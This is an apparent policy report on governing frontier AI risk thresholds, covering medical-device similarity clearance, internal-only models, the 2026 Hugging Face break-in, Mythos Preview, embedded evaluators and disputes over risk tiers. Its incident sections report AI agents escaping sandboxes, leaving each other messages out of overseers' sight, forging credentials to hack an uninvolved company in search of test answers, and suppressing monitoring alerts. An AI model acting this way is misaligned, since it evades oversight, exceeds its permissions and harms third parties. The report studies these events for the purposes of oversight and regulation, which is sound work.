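A company that revises a threshold could apply both the old and new versions to its next few models and publish both results. This would take little extra work, because most of the testing would be the same. Readers could then see whether a model had changed tier because of its capabilities or because of the revised threshold.

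### Clearing medical devices by similarity

American regulators have used similarity to help decide which medical devices can be sold for half a century. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer usually doesn't need a new clinical trial. Most high-risk devices need premarket approval instead, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

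The similarity route, 510(k), handles far more devices than premarket approval. The US Government Accountability Office counted 13,199 510(k) submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices from 2003 to 2007, of which the FDA cleared 90%. The FDA received 217 original applications for premarket approval over the same period.

Once the FDA has cleared a device, later manufacturers can use it as the comparison for their own, so long chains can form. In a 2013 New England Journal of Medicine article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one artificial hip, the metal-on-metal DePuy ASR XL, back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Each device could resemble its predecessors closely enough to be cleared, even though the last differed greatly from anything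 doctors had tested thoroughly.

The overall record is less alarming. Reviewing devices by similarity mostly worked, though it occasionally failed badly. Zuckerman and colleagues examined the FDA's 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k). But there were roughly 12,000 clearances in a similar five-year period, which suggests that well under 1% of cleared devices ended in a recall of this kind. The comparison is rough because some of the recalled devices were older.

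Under an FDA rule, a manufacturer that changes its own device is supposed to compare it with the version the FDA most recently cleared, so changes too small to need clearance individually can need it together. But once the new version is cleared, it becomes the reference for later changes, even though the FDA cleared it only for being similar to another device. An AI policy that copied this rule would do better to reset the comparison only after a full assessment of the model itself. Small changes would also add up faster in AI, since the hip implant took five decades to accumulate its 95 predecessors and OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in four months.

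### Most updates are harmless

Many updates only fix a bug, change a model's tone or make it cheaper to run. A full review of each would take experts away from the models that need them and could delay safety improvements. If a developer had to spend three weeks reviewing an update that blocked a newly discovered way around the model's filters, people could keep using that workaround in the meantime.

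Suppose a company makes 40 updates a year, and a full review takes a team three weeks. Reviewing every update would take 120 team-weeks, more than two teams could do in a year. If the company instead spent one day running automated tests on each update, that would take eight team-weeks. It would also do a full review when an update did worryingly well on the tests or brought the total rise since the last review to fourfold. Six such reviews would add 18 team-weeks, for a total of 26, about a fifth of the time needed to review everything. An important update that the automated tests missed would often still get a full review later, when the total rise reached fourfold.

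OpenAI's approach and the EU's code reflect this reasoning. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built, and the code doesn't require companies to repeat assessments that still hold. The case for light checks is strong as long as the company runs them on every version, including those its product managers consider minor, and limits how much the model can change before the next full review.

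The GPT-5.1 addendum is a reasonable template for the light check. It is short, relies on the full assessment of GPT-5 for most of its conclusions, and reports new tests where the answer might have changed. However, OpenAI's framework sets no limit on how many updates can rely on the same full assessment.

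## Whether unreleased models are covered

A regulator can add up small updates to a model only if it knows about every version, and companies never release many versions. Developers first use their strongest models internally for testing, research and building the next model. Many rules that decide which models need oversight apply only once a model is released, so they can miss the most capable models in existence.

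### Where the rules begin

The EU AI Act regulates a company once it places a model on the market. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. A company sometimes has to notify the Commission before training starts, but it might not have to do so at all for a model it never intends to sell.

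The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* notes that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model that screens European customers' requests would probably qualify. A model that writes code for next year's chatbot is a harder case. Its maker could argue that people might have written the code instead, though that argument gets weaker as AI does more of the work.

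California's SB 53 regulates more of what a company does with its models internally. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer's safety framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

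The company can choose another "reasonable" schedule for the summaries by telling the office in writing, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The company has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. A research model that OpenAI is still training and doesn't plan to sell therefore needs safeguards under the framework only if the company rates it Critical.

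### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It then tested models on difficult hacking problems, with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to get online and leave each other messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

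The attack began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to one internal-only model, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own.

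Signs of trouble appeared long before the attack. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI's security team dealt with a related fault in early July, the leaders in charge did not know the agents had a message board.

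Some of the causes existed only inside the company. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger and bigger risks to get an answer. A review of a finished product doing ordinary work with its safeguards on would probably not have revealed this behavior. OpenAI's rules would have required safeguards during training if the company had rated the models Critical, but it had not.

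### Why California's reporting duty did not reach it

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds of incident. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

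| What a developer must report | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury | No: no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No: no reported harm near that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No: no reported injuries |
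| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report: nobody was hurt, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute only partly supports these reasons. Its rule on deception doesn't require an injury. The rule does exclude some evaluations, but only those designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the misbehaviour also took place before the evaluation, during training.

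The rule on deception arguably applied. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials on the company's own systems, which fits the ordinary meaning of a deceptive technique. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot". But the agents mostly broke through controls without misleading anyone, and the state would also have to show that the chance of a billion-dollar disaster had materially risen.

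The main model may also have been below the law's compute threshold, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has suggested. OpenAI describes the model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, found it "far from clear" that any of the laws in California, New York and Illinois would have required disclosure. Snow's reading is therefore defensible, but he stated it 16 days before OpenAI published its full account, and the law's text doesn't support it as clearly as the news reports suggested.

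A broader reporting duty might have helped. If California had required developers to report any unauthorised escape on to the internet, OpenAI would have had to report its late-May discovery by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, a day after the attack began. An official reading the earlier report might not have understood its importance any better than OpenAI did, but would have had a reason to ask whether the tests were continuing.

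The main objection to a broader reporting duty is that it would require too many reports. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Eighty short, confidential reports would not be much work for a company of OpenAI's size, and the state would learn from them how common the problem is.

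Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face news. But the fact that several companies share the problem supports a reporting rule more than it supports leaving disclosure to each of them.

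Few people now defend the gap. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

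### Mythos Preview and the EU

A company can also release a model to only some people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. The Decoder reports that the programme, called Project Glasswing, had an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations had access, but Anthropic did not name them.

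Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a large advance in hacking ability. It was the only model to have completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

European authorities had to rely on what others told them. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. That agency had not been able to test the model either.

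The lawyers at CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview was capable enough to count as a systemic-risk model, but they were unsure whether the EU had any authority over it. The AI Act also applies when people use an AI system's output in the EU. The lawyers found it unclear whether this covered a model that Anthropic had blocked in Europe but that someone elsewhere used to hack European computers. They thought Anthropic could probably rely on the research exclusion if necessary, because Glasswing did not look like testing in real-world conditions.

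That seems generous to Anthropic. Glasswing's members were using the model to find flaws in software that people rely on every day, which is closer to ordinary use than to a laboratory test. If the model was above the compute threshold in California's law, the law would probably have treated the arrangement as deployment, because the members received the model mainly to use it. The EU's difficulty was that the known members were American and the model was not on sale in Europe.

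The Commission could have tried to designate the model, apparently even without testing it, but CMS did not expect this to achieve much. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that it had not done so by mid-May. A designation would not have changed the White House's opposition to wider access to the model, or the fact that the Commission could not enforce the rules until August. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might simply have wanted proven testers and fewer leaks, and called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity".

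On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. This let one European agency look for flaws, but it did not settle whether Mythos Preview was ever on the EU market. The Commission does not appear to have announced an answer, so the next company to try a limited release outside Europe will face the same uncertainty.

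### What covering internal models would involve

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest reason to cover internal models, because it harmed a company that was neither involved in the test nor a customer for the model. Unreleased models can also be precursors to later ones, and by the time a regulator examines a model at release, its successor may already be in training.

A rule that applies only once a model is released also gives a company a reason to delay releasing its most capable model, or never to release it. The company could keep using that model for its own research and sell a weaker one, and the rule would cover only the weaker model.

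Secrecy is a serious objection to inspecting unreleased models, because inspectors will also learn about methods that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. That risk justifies having few inspectors and making them work on the company's own computers. But frontier companies already trust many employees with parts of the same information, so secrecy is a poor reason to have no inspectors.

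Oversight would also burden research that never leads to a product. OpenAI started training runs for several research models within two months. If each one needed official approval, most of the delay would fall on harmless experiments, including some that aim to make models safer. Lawmakers could limit the problem by covering only models near the frontier, or only those that can act on other computers. Either limit would exempt small experiments without tools or internet access, which hardly need inspection.

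Deciding when to test is harder. A released model usually stays the same long enough to examine, but a model in training keeps changing. If inspectors copied a model on 1 June and finished testing the copy on 22 June, the original would have had three more weeks of training. In one run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common as training went on. A good result early in that run would have been misleading. Inspectors could test at several fixed points, but they would still need to know what happened between tests.

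### Evaluators inside the company

One solution is to keep outsiders inside the company throughout. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026 and set out principles for a law on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says every frontier company should admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and check that they work as described. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators.

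Amodei would also require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a release. In passages quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he extends that power to training and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

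Other governments are considering the same idea. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei writes that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. The EU's AI Office is planning an online workshop on the subject for January 2027.

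The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see, and its examples include internal-only models, records of internal use and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long a company may delay or redact their findings. These questions for experts show that the AI Office is thinking about models that may never reach the European market, but they don't commit the Commission to a view of its legal powers.

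An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard about the agents' internet access within days, though even the company leaders who handled the July fault did not know about the message board. Employee-like access would help most if evaluators automatically received a copy of every security alert, so that they did not have to know whom to ask.

Evaluators already inside a company may also learn more than investigators who arrive later. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. An evaluator who had seen the original records could help settle such a disagreement, if the company could not forbid the evaluator from speaking to the state.

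### Waiting before building the next model

Amodei's other main proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version.

A waiting period would give evaluators a definite start date and time to work before the company relied on the model for research. Fourteen days would often be too short. OpenAI took 25 days to settle its doubt about Astra's hacking ability. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

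The wait would delay AI development by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that model doubles their original speed, and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the original. Over a 60-day wait, they lose 12 days' worth of work at the original speed, and they can make that up in about five and a half days with the new model. If the new model would raise their speed to four times the original, they lose 120 days' worth and need 30 days to catch up. These delays add up over successive generations of models.

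Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They note that Amodei spoke in September of the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that with a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. The two estimates are similar, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so any mistake in it would affect both.

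Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a wait, unless the rule compared each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far from enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. He would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

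### Keeping the strongest models inside

While governments considered how to oversee unreleased models, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company, Mills reported on 24 November. Her sources said the best unreleased models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

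Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and gives defenders more time to prepare, but the model could still escape during a test or be stolen. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit first.

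A company could also sell the results of an internal model's work without selling access to the model. For example, customers of a drug-discovery service might receive promising molecules but never send the model a request. Under the EU's guidelines, a model essential to a service for European customers would count as being on the market, so the company would have the usual duties. In California, the company could argue that it had not made the model available to anyone. If that argument succeeded, it would not have to publish a report on the model, and the state would have to rely on the company's confidential summaries.

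## Who settles a dispute over classification

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, interprets it and applies it to its own models. Outsiders can object that the company has misread its own rules, but no one is required to consider the objection. Outsiders objected twice in 2026, in February over a coding model that OpenAI had just released and in July over the models that broke into Hugging Face.

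### The safeguard that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for hacking at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model must do well on three sets of tests to count as High, but that doing well doesn't prove the model is High. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one set. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High and treated it as High as a precaution.

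The framework calls for tighter security, protection against misuse by customers, and help for people defending computer systems when a model is rated High for hacking. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its overseers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developer's intentions.

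The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, argued that OpenAI had released the model without this last protection. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards apply only when High hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

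OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, because elsewhere the framework identifies the combination of hacking ability and long-range autonomy as a danger. A model that loses track of its plan after ten minutes is less worrying. But in the list of safeguards for a High model, the only condition attached to this safeguard is large-scale internal use, and the list doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

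Even on OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI's own system card says the new model can take on "long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These descriptions don't prove long-range autonomy, since "long" could mean an afternoon to a product team and a week to a safety team, but OpenAI had not published a figure that would settle the question.

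OpenAI handled two doubts about the same model in opposite ways. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it. It could not measure autonomy properly either, but assumed the model lacked it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of High hacking ability was 40%, the chance of long-range autonomy was 30%, and the two were independent. The chance of both would be 12%, well above the 2% at which a $20 million precaution against a $1 billion loss becomes worthwhile. A company that takes precautions when it is unsure about one half of a condition needs a reason not to take them when it is unsure about the other half.

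### How a promise became enforceable

Before 2026, a dispute like this could do little more than embarrass OpenAI. California's SB 53, which took effect five weeks before the launch, lets the state attorney general sue a large developer for breaking a published promise or making misleading statements about its compliance. The developer still chooses most of what goes into its safety framework.

According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would help OpenAI against a charge that it had misdescribed its compliance, since a company can honestly misread an ambiguous rule. It would not help against a charge that OpenAI had failed to follow the framework.

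Judges have long interpreted ambiguous contract terms against whoever wrote them. A safety framework isn't a contract, so a court would not have to do the same here. If it did, OpenAI would probably lose, because it both wrote the rule and called it ambiguous. This approach would encourage companies to write clearly, but also to make fewer specific promises that they could be found to have broken. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as asking companies "basically just" to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it when needed. Strict enforcement of such a law works only if something else stops companies from weakening their plans.

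OpenAI could have avoided the argument by changing its framework before releasing the model. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead published its interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. The interpretation might have been right, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have reached it if the model had not been ready to launch. A company that finds a rule unclear should state its interpretation before it has the test results.

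The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No authority appears to have ruled on the complaint since. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, so a ruling would now concern a model that the company has already replaced.

In a similar complaint today, lawyers might also have to argue over which document California can enforce before they got to what it meant. OpenAI now uses its separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and by July Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project complains that companies write the standards they are graded against. Companies also seem able to move a standard from a document the state can enforce to one it perhaps can't.

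### Whether the July models were Critical

The second dispute began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Several safety specialists said that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development. Nolan (2026) sets out their reasoning in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Under the framework's definition, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways.

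| What the definition requires | Public evidence in late July |
|---|---|
| **First route:** working exploits for unknown flaws | Met: the agents used at least one to reach the internet |
| Flaws "of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| Many well-defended, real-world critical systems | Doubtful: OpenAI's sandbox and Hugging Face were the known targets |
| No human help | Met |
| **Second route:** a new attack strategy, carried out from start to finish | Probably met |
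| A well-defended target | Arguable |
| Only a general goal to work from | Met: the agents had a test to pass, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face |

Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition covered the models, but he pointed to the phrase "of all severity levels" as a possible argument for OpenAI that they were not covered. The phrase could mean that a model has to be able to exploit even the most serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The public did not know whether the agents had done anything like that. Taken literally, the phrase would also exclude a model that found only the most serious flaws, which can't be what OpenAI intended.

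But the phrase applies only to the first route. On the second, the main doubt is whether the target was well defended. OpenAI could cite Yann LeCun's complaint that its sandboxes were badly designed, since breaking out of a bad sandbox shows less ability than breaking out of a good one. Still, the agents also had to get into Hugging Face, which stores other developers' models and presumably tries to keep intruders out. The critics had a good case on the second route and a much weaker one on the first.

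Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson did not answer, but said the company was carrying out a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. It appears never to have published a classification for the other, the internal model to which it attributes most of the attack. It later called Astra its first Critical model, which implies that it had not classified the internal model as Critical.

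The label mattered even though OpenAI paused some of its training anyway, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. Under the framework, a halt at the Critical level lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and outsiders could have asked to see those safeguards.

A ruling would also have clarified how to read the definition in later cases. The Astra decision does this to some extent, since OpenAI did not require proof that the model could break into many critical systems. Under the same generous reading, the critics' case about the July model would look stronger than it did at the time, although Astra's targets were probably harder.

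The break-in also revived the February argument. OpenAI had not applied the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it judged that the model could not work alone for long. The July agents worked for days. Johnston asked, "so where are the safeguards now?" OpenAI might answer that a test isn't large-scale internal deployment, the other condition in the rule. It would then have to explain what it counts as large-scale, since about 1,200 agents were on the message board.

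### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was the first authority to sue OpenAI over the break-in, and his suit avoids the question of tiers. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 under two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety. The state can therefore win without showing that any model was Critical, or that the break-in met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

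The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the main allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of removing protections from models during training, ignoring obvious signs that agents had escaped, and flouting its own policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. Boone notes that the complaint also uses OpenAI's more recent disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

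Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and repay money that people lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If a judge did that and a million people had received one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to award close to that much, but the two sides could still dispute how to count violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

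OpenAI disputes the accusations. Smalley reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one since the break-in, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they don't address the claim about what OpenAI said and did before July.

By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of the claims. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes Bonta comparing AI models with cars and toys, which companies may not build or test in ways that can hurt people without proper safeguards. A court that accepted the comparison would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions. It might read the Preparedness Framework, since the deception claim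 compares OpenAI's promises with its conduct, but it could decide the whole case without interpreting "of all severity levels".

### Six possible arbiters

An arbiter needs enough access to know what the model did and enough independence to rule against the company. It also has to rule while the answer still matters and have some way to enforce the ruling.

| Arbiter | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to bind |
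|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's executives | Complete | None | Days | Complete, including power to rewrite the rule |
| Its board | What management reports, plus what directors think to ask for | Partial | Days to weeks | At OpenAI, a committee can halt a release |
| An attorney general | Subpoenas, which a company may answer thinly | High, but elected | Months | Can sue or negotiate, but not order |
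| A court | Evidence that each side must hand over | High | Often years | Strong, after appeals |
| A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Can demand records and examine models | High | Weeks to months, often with no deadline | Fines and withdrawal from the market |
| An expert panel | Whatever a law or contract gives it | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Weeks to months | Whatever a law or contract gives it |

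California shows how the roles of an attorney general and a court fit together. Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, and the suit followed about seven weeks later. This was quick for a government, but four months had passed since the break-in, and the office says it still lacked a full account of the incidents. The suit should improve its access to evidence, because a judge can punish a party that withholds it.

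An attorney general's office also has to learn the subject as it goes. When 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said the company had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a model it never released, and much of the legal difficulty arises because that model was unreleased. The mistake doesn't undermine the demand for answers, but it does suggest that such an office should hire help before it tries to decide whether a model can find serious flaws in hardened systems.

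An attorney general has much more leverage when a company needs something from the state. OpenAI could not complete its 2025 restructuring without coming to terms with California Attorney General Bonta. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations, which ended with concessions on safety and other matters. The same process produced the conditions on the Safety and Security Committee. It was slow, and the state will rarely get such an opportunity again, but OpenAI agreed to the terms without a judge having to impose them.

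A regulator that issues permits always has leverage over the companies that need them. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, effective immediately, after a series of traffic violations that spread on social media. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets too, although nobody had ordered it to. Waymo had a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the department's permission to run its cars in California. OpenAI needs no state permit to train or test a model, so Bonta has to ask a judge for an order that the department could issue itself if it were dealing with Waymo.

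The comparison makes the regulator's task look a little easier than it is, because a video can show anyone that a car was speeding. Officials would need weeks of tests to tell whether a model is Critical, so an immediate order would rest on suspicion. They could still issue one for a limited time. The owner of a car or a model can tolerate a mistaken order for a month more easily than the public can tolerate a mistaken clearance.

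None of the six scores well in every column. The executives know the most and act the fastest, but their ruling is the one in dispute. A court can overrule them, but probably only after the model has been retired. A ruling from someone other than the executives matters most in the first few weeks, while a company is deciding whether to launch a model or restart its training. At OpenAI, only the board could currently give one that soon, and the public has never seen it settle a dispute of this kind.

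Some disputes would disappear if fewer duties depended on a classification. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins, and to tighten their security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning that the cost could give established companies a "moat" against smaller ones, though he accepts that such protections may be necessary. If lawmakers exempted small developers to address this concern, someone would have to decide which developers qualified, but revenue is easier to check than a model's long-range autonomy.

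### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to let outside experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a classification worth billions of dollars. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the companies' earlier agreements, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology ended when OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Microsoft could therefore lose valuable rights through a decision by OpenAI, which would gain from ending them.

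The agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 changed this. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified the claim or until 2030, whichever came first.

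This panel had advantages that a safety panel would lack. Both companies had lawyers, engineers and a lot of money at stake, and they wanted opposite answers, so each had a reason to look for flaws in the other's evidence. When a company decides that its own model is below a danger threshold, the people who might suffer from a mistake have no contract with the company and no right to see the tests.

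The agreement's panel would begin work only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it had no role if OpenAI reached AGI and kept quiet. A safety panel could easily copy this weakness. It was tolerable in the agreement because OpenAI stood to gain from making the declaration. But a developer stands to lose from declaring its model Critical, so a safety panel that waited for the developer's declaration might never begin work.

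The companies do not appear to have named any panel members, and the panel seems to have lost its purpose within six months, when they amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue to 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs to 2032, and neither the payments nor the licence depends on anyone's judgement about AGI.

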